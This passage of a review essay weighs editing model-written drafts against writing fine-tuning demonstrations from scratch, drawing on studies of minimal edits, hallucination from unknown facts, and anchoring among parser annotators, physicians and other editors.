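Occhipinti and colleagues then fine-tuned three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models pre-trained on the same data in the same order. They trained one version of each size on raw drafts and another on the same number of edited dialogues. People rated 100 generated dialogues from each. The repetition rate measures how often word sequences recur, excluding the point where a model starts to loop.

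| Model and training data | Seems machine-written (1–5) | Understandable (1–5) | Repetition rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, raw | 4.24 | 2.99 | 1.53 | 14.0 |
| 1.4B, edited | 4.14 | 2.98 | 1.43 | 11.6 |
| 6.9B, raw | 4.04 | 3.43 | 2.02 | 13.1 |
| 6.9B, edited | 3.89 | 3.38 | 1.71 | 10.5 |
| 12B, raw | 4.08 | 3.45 | 1.49 | 11.7 |
| 12B, edited | 3.93 | 3.49 | 1.78 | 11.0 |

Naturalness improved slightly at every model size, by 0.10 to 0.15 points, roughly a third of the improvement in the training data. Each average comes from about 300 ratings, and if individual ratings vary by about one point, a difference of 0.15 is a little under two standard errors. Understandability showed no pattern. Editing reduced repetition in the two smaller models and increased it in the largest.

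The perplexity results are the hardest to interpret, although they appear to favour editing most clearly. Occhipinti and colleagues tested each model on held-out dialogues of its own kind, and edited text may simply be easier to predict. Testing this way can also favour the raw drafts. The 12B model trained on them guessed the exact next word 62.7% of the time, against 61.2% for the one trained on edited dialogues, probably because ChatGPT's polite endings are so predictable. When the researchers left out the last 30% of every test dialogue, the gap shrank to 0.2 points.

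The paper concludes that editing matters more for smaller models. The perplexity and repetition results support this, but the naturalness ratings don't, since the 12B model gained as much as the 6.9B one.

The raw training sets also contained the dialogues that editors had thrown out, about 17% of the total, so some of the gain may come from discarding bad drafts rather than correcting the others. Because no model was trained on the written dialogues, HED-IT doesn't measure how much model quality, if any, is lost by using editing instead of writing.

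### Minimal edits against human solutions

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, did include human-written answers. They took five datasets of full solutions or explanations written by people, and had the model they were about to train answer the same questions. They put its correct answers into the new training set unchanged. GPT-4 corrected the wrong ones, under instructions to keep as many of the original words as possible. They called this "minimal change". For comparison, they also trained on answers that GPT-4 wrote itself.

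The table gives the accuracy of Mistral-7B-Instruct on each task after training on that task. The perplexity of the training answers, measured on Mistral before training, is in brackets.

| Task | Human solutions | Minimal edits | GPT-4's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.434 (4.5) | 0.562 (1.7) | 0.597 (2.3) |
| MATH, algebra | 0.206 (5.8) | 0.314 (1.9) | 0.302 (2.2) |
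| ECQA (common sense) | 0.680 (51.3) | 0.699 (3.8) | 0.722 (6.4) |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.276 (7.8) | 0.354 (2.8) | 0.354 (3.4) |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.323 (5.7) | 0.409 (2.2) | 0.366 (4.7) |

Training on minimally edited model outputs produced better results than training on human solutions on every task. Mistral scored 0.413 on GSM8K before any training, and training on a thousand human solutions barely changed that score. After training on human ECQA explanations, its GSM8K score fell to 0.258, whereas it scored 0.433 after training on minimal edits of its own ECQA answers. This fits the evidence that training on a model's own text causes less forgetting.

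Llama2-13B-chat showed a similar but weaker pattern. Its GSM8K accuracy was 0.364 after fine-tuning on human solutions and 0.433 after fine-tuning on minimal edits, but on MBPP all the methods ended at about 0.20. Some of Mistral's gains are also less certain than they look. Its rise from 0.323 to 0.409 on HumanEval amounts to solving 14 more of the 164 problems.

It is unclear how far this carries over to human editors. GPT-4 was much better at these tasks than the models it corrected, as a competent contractor might be, but it still left some wrong answers uncorrected. It is harder to assume that a person would edit as sparingly as GPT-4 did. Some drafts were already correct and needed no editing, so the minimal-edit set is partly a selection of the model's own successes. A team that copied the procedure would need a reliable way to tell which drafts to leave alone, which exists for school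 mathematics but not for most chat prompts.

### Familiar wording or fuller working

Ren and colleagues attribute the result to familiarity, meaning that a model learns better from text to which it already assigns high probability. An obvious alternative explanation is that the human solutions were terse. They averaged 129 tokens on GSM8K, against 177 for the minimal edits, and a model that works through a problem in writing benefits from training on solutions that show the steps.

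Terseness can't fully explain why human solutions were less effective, because on MBPP the minimal edits were slightly shorter than the human programs (64 tokens against 72) and still improved Mistral more. To test the effect of length directly, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 expand the human solutions into detailed steps while keeping their wording where possible. On GSM8K, the expanded solutions averaged 315 tokens and brought Mistral to 0.506, while GPT-4's own answers averaged 180 tokens and brought it to 0.597. Expansion closed somewhat less than half of the gap between the human solutions and GPT-4's answers. It closed about a sixth of the gap on algebra and none of it on ECQA, although the ECQA explanations had become more than four times as long.

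Even the GSM8K gain is not clearly due to length, because when GPT-4 added detail to the solutions, it also made them more familiar to the model, lowering their perplexity from 4.5 to 2.6.

In a second test, the researchers varied the wording of the answers and tried to keep the content fixed. They had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers, then put the lower-perplexity version for each question in one training set and the higher-perplexity version in another. Training on the lower-perplexity versions, which were more familiar to the model, gave higher scores on both GSM8K (0.600 versus 0.547) and algebra (0.303 versus 0.231).

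This is good evidence that wording matters, but wording accounts for only part of the difference. The unfamiliar GSM8K paraphrases had a higher perplexity than the human solutions (5.6 versus 4.5), yet Mistral reached 0.547 with the paraphrases and only 0.434 with the human solutions. So unfamiliar wording accounts for about 5 of the 16 points between human solutions and GPT-4's answers. In algebra it may account for about 7 of 10. The rest presumably comes from the answers' content, such as which steps they spell out and in what order.

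Another result from the same experiments doesn't fit the familiarity explanation well. Mistral was also trained on minimal edits of Llama's drafts, which were less likely under Mistral than edits of its own drafts (an average perplexity of 3.5 against 2.5). Compared with training on edits of its own drafts, it did slightly worse on the two mathematics tasks and slightly better on the other three tasks.

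Some of the same researchers later conceded in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Ren, Chen and Liu, 2025) that perplexity is an imperfect measure. For Mistral on GSM8K, step-by-step answers had a higher perplexity than direct answers from Claude (2.09 against 1.96) but produced the better model (0.627 against 0.592). Verbose, repetitive text tends to have low perplexity whether or not the model would write that way. Their alternative first shows the model one of its own answers to a different question, then measures the probability it assigns to the candidate answer. No one way of producing answers was best on every task. Using 50 examples to choose a method for each task gave an average accuracy of 64.2%, only 0.66 points above the best single method.

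Someone comparing two batches of data can treat a perplexity of 51 against 4 as a warning worth acting on, but can conclude very little from a difference between 2.0 and 2.3.

### Better summaries, similar models

The case for starting from drafts is weaker for summaries, which are closer to ordinary chat, than for mathematics and code, which have right answers. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues wrote comments on 100 machine summaries of Reddit posts, and a model revised each summary to fit the comment. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the revisions. Judges preferred its summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points, compared with 44% for GPT-3 trained on the unrevised drafts. The study did not train a model on human summaries for comparison, and Reddit users' summaries of their own posts are not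 a strong baseline.

The follow-up was much larger and did make that comparison. For Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, experienced annotators commented on a draft summary of each of 5,000 posts and then wrote an ideal summary of their own. The human summaries were clearly the better texts. Judges preferred them to the drafts 83.2% of the time, and preferred the revisions to the drafts 69.1% of the time. But this advantage didn't reach the models:

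| GPT-3 trained on 5,000 | Wins against human summaries | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Unrevised drafts | 27.3% | not tested |
| Revised drafts | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |

Scheurer and colleagues present this as a win for revision, but with standard errors of 1.7 or 1.8 points on each figure, it is safer to read the result as a tie. Even a tie is interesting, since one set of texts was so much better than the other. GPT-3 assigned lower probability to the human summaries, with an average loss of 1.61 against 1.37 for the revisions, which again suggests that it was less able to learn from them. However, the model trained on revisions moved further from the original GPT-3 than the one trained on human summaries. The researchers had expected the opposite, as would anyone who thinks training on edited drafts changes a model less.

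The human summaries weren't written entirely from scratch either. Each annotator had already compared two machine summaries and criticised a third, and the instructions allowed them to reuse parts of these. Independent summaries might have been less like what the model would write, or might have covered points that the machine summaries had led annotators to overlook.

Annotators took 182.5 seconds on average to write a comment, only 7% less than the 195.5 seconds they took to write a summary. Summaries of at most 48 tokens are an unfavourable case for commenting, because reading the post takes much of the effort either way. Comparing two summaries took only 61.5 seconds. Scheurer and colleagues used those comparisons to train a reward model, which picked the best of 64 summaries from an existing instruction-following model. That approach won 45.1% in the second evaluation, more than fine-tuning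 on either kind of summary, though generating 64 summaries for every post takes a lot of compute.

### Replacing weak written answers

Written answers are only as good as the people and conditions that produce them. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) starts from poor ones and uses a model to repair the dataset. Its human experiment gave online workers one to two minutes to answer each of 1,000 general instructions. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, described a forest missing from maps. (It is a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees.)

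Each round of repair splits the dataset in half and trains a separate model on each half. Each model then answers the prompts from the half it didn't see, because a model tends to repeat the mistakes in the answers it trained on, but often does better on new prompts than the people who wrote those answers. Workers compare the two answers to each prompt, and the model's answer replaces the human one if they prefer it. In the human experiment, at most 10% of the answers could change per round. A fresh model then trains on the repaired set.

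In more than 20% of cases, workers were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better. Models trained on the repaired data kept improving over two rounds, as judged by GPT-4o, while preference optimization with similar comparisons levelled off or improved slowly. In simulated experiments, replacing the same share of answers without human comparisons made the models worse.

The procedure replaces answers rather than editing them, but it bears on the choice between writing and editing because it shows that hurried human writing can be worse than the output of a model trained on that writing. A budget that allows two minutes per answer is probably better spent on checking drafts. The experiment doesn't show that this holds for specialists with enough time, and the researchers doubt that time pressure leads to the same mistakes people make on truly difficult tasks.

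### Facts the model does not have

Another argument against written answers is that they may teach a model to make up facts. Suppose a writer knows, or looks up, the birthplace of a minor composer, and the model has no information about it. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to give that birthplace in response to that question. It may also teach the model to answer questions about obscure people with a specific place name, whether or not it knows the right one, so that it makes up a birthplace for the next obscure composer.

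Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2 with short factual questions. For each question, they prompted the model in ten ways, took the most likely answer and 16 random samples each time, and counted the fact as unknown if the right answer never appeared. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training data and tested the model on different questions.

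The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, the unknown facts did almost no harm because the model had hardly learned them. After 50 epochs, it had learned them all, and they did a lot of harm. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% with early stopping and 25.8% after 50 epochs. On questions that PaLM 2 had originally answered correctly under every prompt, that model's score fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

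A simple regression fits these results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the training set. If half the facts are known and half are unknown, the model should score about 40.6% after learning only the known half and about 36.4% after learning both halves.

The most useful facts for training were those the model got right only some of the time. Training on these gave 43.6% accuracy, against 40.5% for facts it always got right. For example, when asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, PaLM 2 sometimes answered Belmopan and sometimes, correctly, Punta Gorda. An editor who changes Belmopan to Punta Gorda in a draft supplies this kind of example.

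*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in longer texts. Llama-2 7B wrote biographies of 500 people, once unaided and once with retrieved documents. With documents, 55.4% of its claims were correct, compared with 39.1% without them. But the model trained on the biographies written with documents was modestly less accurate when it later wrote unaided, with 35.7% of its claims correct, compared with 37.9% for the model trained on the unaided biographies. It stated about as many true facts per biography and roughly two more false ones. When the researchers instead used preference optimization, with the biographies written with documents as the better answers and the unaided ones as the worse, accuracy fell to 23.5%.

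The remedy was to divide the prompts by whether they called for facts. For those that did, the model wrote the training answers itself, guided by a few human examples. The rest kept their human-written answers. Combined with a preference stage that rewarded accuracy, this raised factual accuracy on biographies by 5.6 points over the standard procedure without making the model less helpful.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that names a model has newly learned become more probable even in unrelated contexts. It also cites a finding by Kang and colleagues that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers that accompanied unfamiliar questions in its training data. If that is right, training answers that admit uncertainty on such questions can also teach the model caution.

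None of these experiments compared edited drafts with answers written from scratch. An edited draft probably contains fewer facts the model doesn't know, because most of its content came from the model, but any factual correction may add one. Before training, a team could sample the model several times on a corrected fact. If the right answer never appears, deleting or hedging the claim may be safer than correcting it. Claims familiar to the model can also be false, and editors miss some of these.

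### Skills missing from the drafts

Drafts are a poor starting point when the model can't do what the training is supposed to teach. Ren and colleagues asked Mistral to rewrite human solutions in its own style. It kept the right final answer in 91% of the common-sense explanations and 74% of the GSM8K solutions, but in only 24% of the algebra ones. Training on the roughly 240 algebra rewrites that kept the right answer gave 19.6% accuracy, compared with 17.4% for the original human solutions to the same problems. But training on all 1,000 human solutions gave 20.6%, because they also covered the problems Mistral couldn't handle.

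A model can also reach a correct final answer without the skill the task is meant to teach. On ECQA, a multiple-choice dataset, Ren and colleagues trained Mistral on its own answers that picked the right option. It scored 0.586, compared with 0.680 when trained on human explanations. They read the model's answers and found that many had reached the right option through unsound reasoning. An editor who checks only the final answers would miss these errors.

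A capable editor can make up for a weak draft, up to a point. Mistral solved only 18.5% of the algebra problems before training, yet it learned more from minimally edited versions of its own answers than from human solutions. GPT-4, the editor, must have replaced much of the working in those drafts, and its instructions allowed it to write the working itself when a draft had none. Editing this heavily involves much of the work of writing a solution and requires the same expertise.

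Missing habits are harder to fix by editing than missing steps, because a draft can look fine without them. Suppose a model almost never asks what the user meant, while good writers would ask in response to 30% of vague prompts. An editor has little reason to replace a competent answer with a question, even if the answer relies on a guess about the user's meaning. If editors make that change in one draft in twenty, only about 5% of the training examples for these prompts will ask for clarification, however carefully the editors correct everything else.

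### When to edit and when to write

The time saved depends mostly on how many drafts are worth keeping. Suppose it takes $r$ minutes to read and judge a draft, a further $e$ minutes to edit a usable one, and $w$ minutes to write an answer from scratch when the draft is hopeless. Editing saves time overall if the usable share $s$ satisfies

$$s > \frac{r}{w - e}$$

The HED-IT annotator took about 3.5 minutes to write a dialogue and about 1.5 minutes to edit one. If half a minute of the editing time went on judging the draft, and unusable drafts are replaced by dialogues written from scratch, editing saves time overall once more than a fifth of the drafts are usable. For two-sentence summaries, commenting took nearly as long as writing, so a few unusable drafts would cancel the saving.

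Editing suits long answers on tasks the model already does fairly well, especially where someone can check the result. The best evidence comes from reasoning and code, although GPT-4 did the editing there. Editing also suits projects whose writers would be rushed or no more capable than the model. The models in these experiments date from 2020 to 2024, and current ones produce far more usable drafts. That strengthens the case for editing over writing, but also means more drafts need no human work.

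Writing demonstrations from scratch is worth the extra time when most of the model's drafts fail, or when the aim is to teach a skill or habit that the model rarely shows. The writers need to be better at the task than the model and have time to do it properly. Their answers should stay close to facts the model can already produce at least occasionally, unless the plan is to stop training early.

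Most projects contain both kinds of prompt and can use a different method for each. Cohere's practice of keeping human-written answers for the prompts its models failed on is a sensible default. A pilot of a few hundred prompts, with the time recorded for each answer, will show which prompts suit each method.

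## How closely editors keep to the draft

Editors leave much of a draft alone. The people who corrected ChatGPT's dialogues for HED-IT, for example, left half the turns untouched. An editor may leave text alone because it is right, or because its faults are too small to justify the time needed to check and retype it. The editor may also think the text is right only because it is already on the screen, and would have written something else on a blank page. Only this third case is anchoring, and an edit rate can't distinguish it from the other two.

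Better pay or better tools can help when corrections take too much effort, but they do little when the editor believes the wrong answer.

### How to isolate anchoring

Take the draft that told a cook to boil an egg for ten minutes when the yolk should stay soft. To see what the draft does to editors, a team needs to know how often they would make the same mistake without it. For any feature $x$ of an answer, such as "ten minutes", the draft's pull is

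$$\text{pull}(x) = P(x \text{ in answer} \mid x \text{ in draft}) - P(x \text{ in answer} \mid \text{no draft})$$

Suppose three groups of 100 people answer the prompt. The numbers are invented.

| What the group sees | Answers with "ten minutes" |
|---|---|
| No draft | 10 |
| A draft with six minutes | 2 |
| A draft with ten minutes | 40 |

The wrong draft causes 30 of the 40 mistakes per hundred editors, because 10 editors would have made the mistake anyway. The good draft prevents 8 of those 10 mistakes. If a share $w$ of all drafts is wrong, editors return $40w + 2(1-w)$ wrong answers per hundred, which is fewer than the writers' 10 as long as $w$ is below about 21%. So equally suggestible editors can produce better or worse data than writers, depending on how good the drafts are.

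To divide the 30 points between effort and anchoring, the team removes the draft and asks everybody how long to boil the egg, so that the right answer takes no more effort than the wrong one. If 25 of the people who saw the wrong draft still say ten minutes, against 10 of those who saw no draft, the draft changed about 15 people's judgement. The other 15 points come from people who left the mistake in even though they could give the right time when asked. Most of the experiments below leave out this step, so they measure a draft's effect without showing how much of it is anchoring.

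Many features of an answer, such as its wording, have no single correct version. For these features, a team can give two different but equally good drafts to different editors and check whether each final text resembles the draft it came from.

### Correcting a parser's output

The clearest measurement comes from dependency parsing. A dependency parser is a program that links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, called its head, and labels the relation. In "peel the egg", the head of "egg" is "peel", and the label is "object". Linguists often build reference data for parsers by correcting a parser's output, for the same reason that data teams edit model drafts.

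Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested this practice with five students who had months of annotation experience, using 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student annotated it from scratch and another reviewed the result. A third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected that of the RBG parser. The roles were random, and reviewers didn't know whether a person or a program had produced the annotation. To accept a line, they had to delete a mark on it, which made it harder to approve the line without looking.

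That gave three reference versions of every sentence. The table shows how often each parser's head and label both matched the reference.

| Reference version | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, then reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers tie when scored against the from-scratch version, but whichever parser supplied the draft wins by three or four points when they are scored against corrected output. Parser quality can't explain this, because the winner changes with the draft. The reviewers' effort could explain part of the gap, since accepting a line took less typing than correcting it.

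On average, a parser's measured error fell by 36% when the reference was a corrected version of its own output. Scoring a model against edited versions of its own drafts will probably inflate its scores in a similar way.

Each parser also scored two or three points higher on the other parser's corrected output than on the from-scratch version. Reviewers evidently kept choices that both parsers tend to make. To test whether this did harm, Berzak and colleagues had the fifth student rank the competing versions without knowing their origin. When a reviewer had approved a choice that only one parser made, the from-scratch alternative ranked higher about 80% of the time. When both parsers had made the same choice, that figure fell to 58% for heads and 52% for labels. Much of what the reviewers kept was therefore acceptable, and the damage came mainly from mistakes peculiar to one parser.

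The judges preferred the from-scratch version in 58% to 64% of disagreements over heads and labels, but the versions disagreed on only about 6% of words. Subtracting the cases where the judges preferred the corrected output leaves a net loss of quality on 1% to 2% of words.

Part of this loss comes from the number of annotators rather than the parser, since two people had worked on the from-scratch version and only one on each corrected version. In a separate experiment on newspaper sentences, a review pass raised agreement between two from-scratch annotations by 1.1 points for heads and 1.7 for labels. If each annotation contributed half of the rise, one extra pass accounts for between half a point and one point, a sizeable share of the loss.

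### A parser that did no harm

Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) reached a more encouraging conclusion in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*. Four annotators worked on eight Czech texts of 1,250 words each. Each annotated four texts from scratch and the other four by correcting a parser's output. With no other help, they got 95.0% of heads and labels right when correcting and 94.5% when working from scratch. Each figure has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the results don't show a clear difference in accuracy. Working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long.

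Annotators who corrected the parser's output also agreed with each other more. Their kappa for labels, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.99, compared with 0.96 for annotation from scratch. Mikulová and colleagues attribute this to the parser's influence on the annotators. Both studies found that the draft influenced annotators, but they differ on whether it made the result worse. Higher agreement can't settle this, because annotators also agree when they keep the same mistake.

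The quality of the drafts most likely explains the difference. The Czech parser got about 91% of heads and labels right on 2,000 sentences from the same source, though somewhat less on the experiment's own texts because some annotation rules had changed. The English parsers scored 82%. They had been trained on web text and then applied to learners' sentences, which contained grammatical mistakes. As in the egg example, editors' tendency to keep to the draft can help when most drafts are right and do harm when too many are wrong.

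The Czech comparison was also fairer, because it gave each method the same number of human passes. Its reference data is weaker and might slightly favour the parser, because two of the four annotations of each text started from the parser's output. The people who set the guidelines compared all four and settled the disagreements, so a parser error that both correctors kept would still show up as a disagreement if at least one of the people working from scratch avoided it.

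A data team's situation is like the Czech case when it edits drafts on tasks the model already does well, but closer to the case of the learners' essays when it uses edited drafts to train the model in an unfamiliar field.

### Physicians who edit replies to patients

Replies to patients are closer to the kind of text a chatbot writes. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, had six radiation oncologists answer realistic but invented messages from cancer patients. The oncologists first wrote their own replies, then edited GPT-4's drafts. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Physicians agreed more on the clinical content when they edited drafts (kappa 0.52) than when they wrote their own replies (kappa 0.10).

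The edited replies were similar in content to the drafts and different from what the oncologists had written unaided. Compared with the unaided replies, the drafts contained more education and self-care advice but were less likely to tell patients to come in or to say what the physician would do next. Some of the extra material was probably welcome, since a busy physician may write 34 words only because typing takes time. A missing instruction to come in is harder to see as an improvement. The oncologists judged that 7.1% of the drafts risked severe harm if sent unedited, mostly because they were wrong about how urgent the case was.

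Chen and colleagues suspect anchoring, but they gave no editor a deliberately wrong draft, so their design can't distinguish anchoring from saved effort or from real approval of the longer text.

According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed all four. Ninety percent of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

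epocrates, a medical reference service, adds a useful detail about the same experiment. Between 13 and 15 physicians failed to correct each faulty draft, but only 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out entirely unedited, which is seven to nine physicians per draft. So for each faulty draft, at least four people changed something and still left the error in. An edited answer is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked the facts. Since every physician saw a draft, the experiment doesn't show how many would have made the same mistakes alone.

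A test with radiologists comes closer to isolating judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested diagnostic category that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

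Choosing another category presumably takes no more typing than accepting the suggested one, so the effort of making a change explains little of this, though the effort of looking carefully may explain more. The fall also includes the help from right suggestions, so it overstates the harm from wrong ones. Still, expertise was clearly only a partial defence. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) likewise reports anchoring among crowdworkers who saw a language model's suggestions on a deliberately ambiguous task, and leaves open whether specialists would resist it better.

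Physicians in daily practice can ignore a draft, and often do, unlike contractors who have to edit every draft they are given. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the drafts they received. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that physicians who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of its wording. That figure overstates how closely physicians keep to drafts overall, because it excludes those who used less.

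Editors also vary widely around the average. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* found that physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in AI-written notes of clinic visits, but individual physicians' averages ran from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of that spread comes from their specialties. Still, if a data team's editors varied as much, some would produce demonstrations that were nearly unedited model output, and others would produce demonstrations that were mostly rewritten.

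### Errors that survive editing

Editing can still remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. According to the review, omissions may be particularly hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. In instructions for boiling an egg, for example, an editor can see that "ten minutes" is wrong, but has no such cue when the draft omits that the egg should go into water that is already boiling.

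Harmless but unnecessary material survives for a different reason, which is that a physician who is short of time will sensibly fix errors first. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and extra details in AI drafts both give physicians more editing to do. In one live trial covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, physicians kept the drafts' pleasantries while changing the substance. That outcome is fine for the patient but mixed for fine-tuning, because the model trains on the pleasantries too.

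### Models as ghostwriters

*Large Language Model in Creative Work* compared using a model as a ghostwriter, which produced most of an advertisement's text, with using it as a sounding board, which commented on what the person had written. Experts and non-experts wrote advertisements with and without this help, and the researchers counted their clicks on social media. Ghostwriting brought no significant benefit and made the experts' advertisements worse, while feedback improved the non-experts' advertisements. The researchers concluded from an analysis of the texts that ghostwriting had anchored the writers.

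This study is the best evidence here that starting from a draft can waste a skilled writer's ability, because it measured the quality of the results in the real world and included a group with no draft. It doesn't show that experts should never edit drafts. A model's most likely wording is unusually ill-suited to advertisements because they have to stand out, while a correct answer about boiling eggs doesn't have to.

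Writers might change a draft more if they cared more about the result. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that people should care about, such as wedding vows and apologies. Its 81 participants supplied the details, received a draft of about 150 words and edited it to sound like themselves. They also wrote similar pieces without help. The researchers then used a model trained to recognise authors to measure how similar the texts were in style.

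Editing moved the drafts toward each person's own style by 0.55 standard deviations, but the edited texts remained closer to the model's style than to the person's by 1.43 standard deviations. Participants still felt that the edited texts represented them as well as their unaided writing did. Laziness therefore doesn't fully explain why they stayed so close to the drafts, since people who think a text already sounds like them have no reason to keep editing. The measure may also capture stylistic habits that matter little to anyone.

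A draft's polish may also discourage editing. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers edited abstracts for a hypothetical conference. When they didn't know who had written an abstract, they made fewer changes to AI-written ones, which they found more readable. When they did know, they edited the two kinds by more similar amounts, mainly because they changed human-written abstracts less. Reviewers accepted both kinds equally often, so the lighter editing may have been appropriate. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) analysed the keystrokes from this experiment and found that editing didn't eliminate the statistical differences between AI-written and human-written abstracts.

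For a data team, the practical point is that telling editors a machine wrote the draft probably won't make them edit much more.

### What editing rules select for

Editors also follow their guidelines. Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) built *Beemo*, a collection of 2,187 expert-edited answers, to test programs that detect machine-written text. They told their 25 editors to change 20% to 40% of each answer. Editors pressed a button marked "Too bad" if an answer needed more changes than that, or "Already perfect" if it needed none, and the team discarded both groups of answers.

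Requiring editors to change a set percentage of each answer filters out the model's best and worst answers, as NVIDIA's exclusions for *HelpSteer3* did. The rule excludes an answer that needs 60% new text, so the model can't learn from its correction. A percentage target can also distort the edits themselves. Suppose the target is 20% and a 100-word answer has one wrong number. Correcting the number changes only 1% of the answer, so the editor has to find another nineteen words to change, and the model then also trains on changes that reflect only the editor's preferences.

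Beemo's guidelines did call the range "not strict", and the editors took them at their word. They changed 70% on average. Several told Artemova and colleagues that the range was hard to keep to and that rewriting a whole section can work better than patching it. (The 70% isn't comparable with a TER, because the software that produced it doesn't count a moved phrase as a single edit.)

Even these heavy edits stayed fairly close to the drafts. On average, an edited version was 131 insertions, deletions and substitutions away from its draft, while an answer that someone else had written from scratch for the same prompt was 199 away. Artemova and colleagues note that the core content stayed the same even where the edit rate was high. The gap between 131 and 199 shows that a 70% edit rate doesn't make an answer independent of its draft, but it doesn't measure anchoring, because two people working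 independently would also differ from each other.

Changes in length also hint at how much instructions matter. Beemo's drafts averaged 216 tokens, the edited versions 184 and the independent human answers 153, so the editors removed about half of the drafts' excess over the human answers. The oncologists removed only 9 of their drafts' 135 extra words. Beemo's guidelines listed repetition and needless introductions among the things to fix, while the oncologists only had to make the reply clinically acceptable. The editors and texts also differed, so this evidence is suggestive at best. A team that wants short answers should probably say so in the guidelines.

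### Choices for a data team

None of these studies fine-tuned a model on the edited text, so the support for each of the following measures comes from other kinds of work.

Editors can decide on the content before they see a draft. Hosanagar and Ahn (2024), in *Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration*, tested a version of this approach with 285 students who wrote short stories with ChatGPT. One group came up with the idea and outline themselves and let the model write the draft. Another could only accept or reject the model's output at every stage. Raters scored the first group's stories 0.34 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the groups' total time didn't differ significantly. A third group, which worked jointly with the model throughout, did as well as the first.

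For a factual prompt, the editor might write down an answer, such as "about six minutes", before opening the draft. None of these studies tried this, but it takes little effort and records what the editor thought beforehand. It would probably protect content better than wording, since participants in the wedding-vow study also supplied the content first and the model's style still showed in the text.

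The advertising experiment supports having a person write first and the model comment afterward, at least for non-experts. This produces a human-written demonstration that incorporates some of the model's advice, but the team loses most of the time that starting from a model's draft would have saved.

A team can measure how strongly a draft influences editors by giving two editors different drafts of the same answer and comparing their edited versions. Berzak and colleagues showed that this method works, and a team could repeat it on a hundred prompts. They also proposed, but didn't test, a remedy in which people review only the parts on which several parsers agree and do the rest from scratch. For a chat answer, this might mean sampling several drafts and blanking out any fact on which they conflict. If the samples give four, six and ten minutes, the editor sees no number and has to supply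 one.

Planted errors measure how carefully editors check the drafts. The experiments with physicians and radiologists show that planted errors can expose serious lapses, but not that they make anyone more careful. Four planted errors are too few to grade one person, since an editor who normally catches half of all errors will miss all four about 6% of the time. Even with twenty, the estimate of that editor's catch rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, and before training, the team has to remove every planted error that the editors didn't correct.

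There is better evidence for giving editors a second source of information beside the draft. For some of the texts, Mikulová and colleagues gave their annotators automatic consistency checks and a separate human analysis of the same sentences. Annotators correcting the parser's output were 96.6% accurate with both aids and 95.0% accurate with neither. The checks alone made no clear difference. For factual answers, the equivalent might be a trusted reference text and a program that checks the arithmetic.

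Payment is the least tested of these choices and perhaps the easiest to get wrong. At $2 per answer, an editor who approves a draft after two minutes earns $60 an hour, and one who spends ten minutes rewriting a bad draft earns $12. Paying for each change would reward needless changes. Hourly pay avoids both problems, though it needs some check on quality. A separate, higher rate for answers where the editor discards the draft and starts again would also avoid them.

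## What translation research found in post-edited text

The effect of a draft on its editor is easier to study in translation, because the source text determines most of what the translation has to say. A prompt about boiling an egg, by contrast, has many good answers, so it is hard to know what an editor would have written without the draft. Researchers can have one professional translate a text from scratch and another correct a machine's draft, then compare the two versions with each other and with the draft. There is also a lot of material, since the translation industry was already holding conferences on post-editing by 1981.

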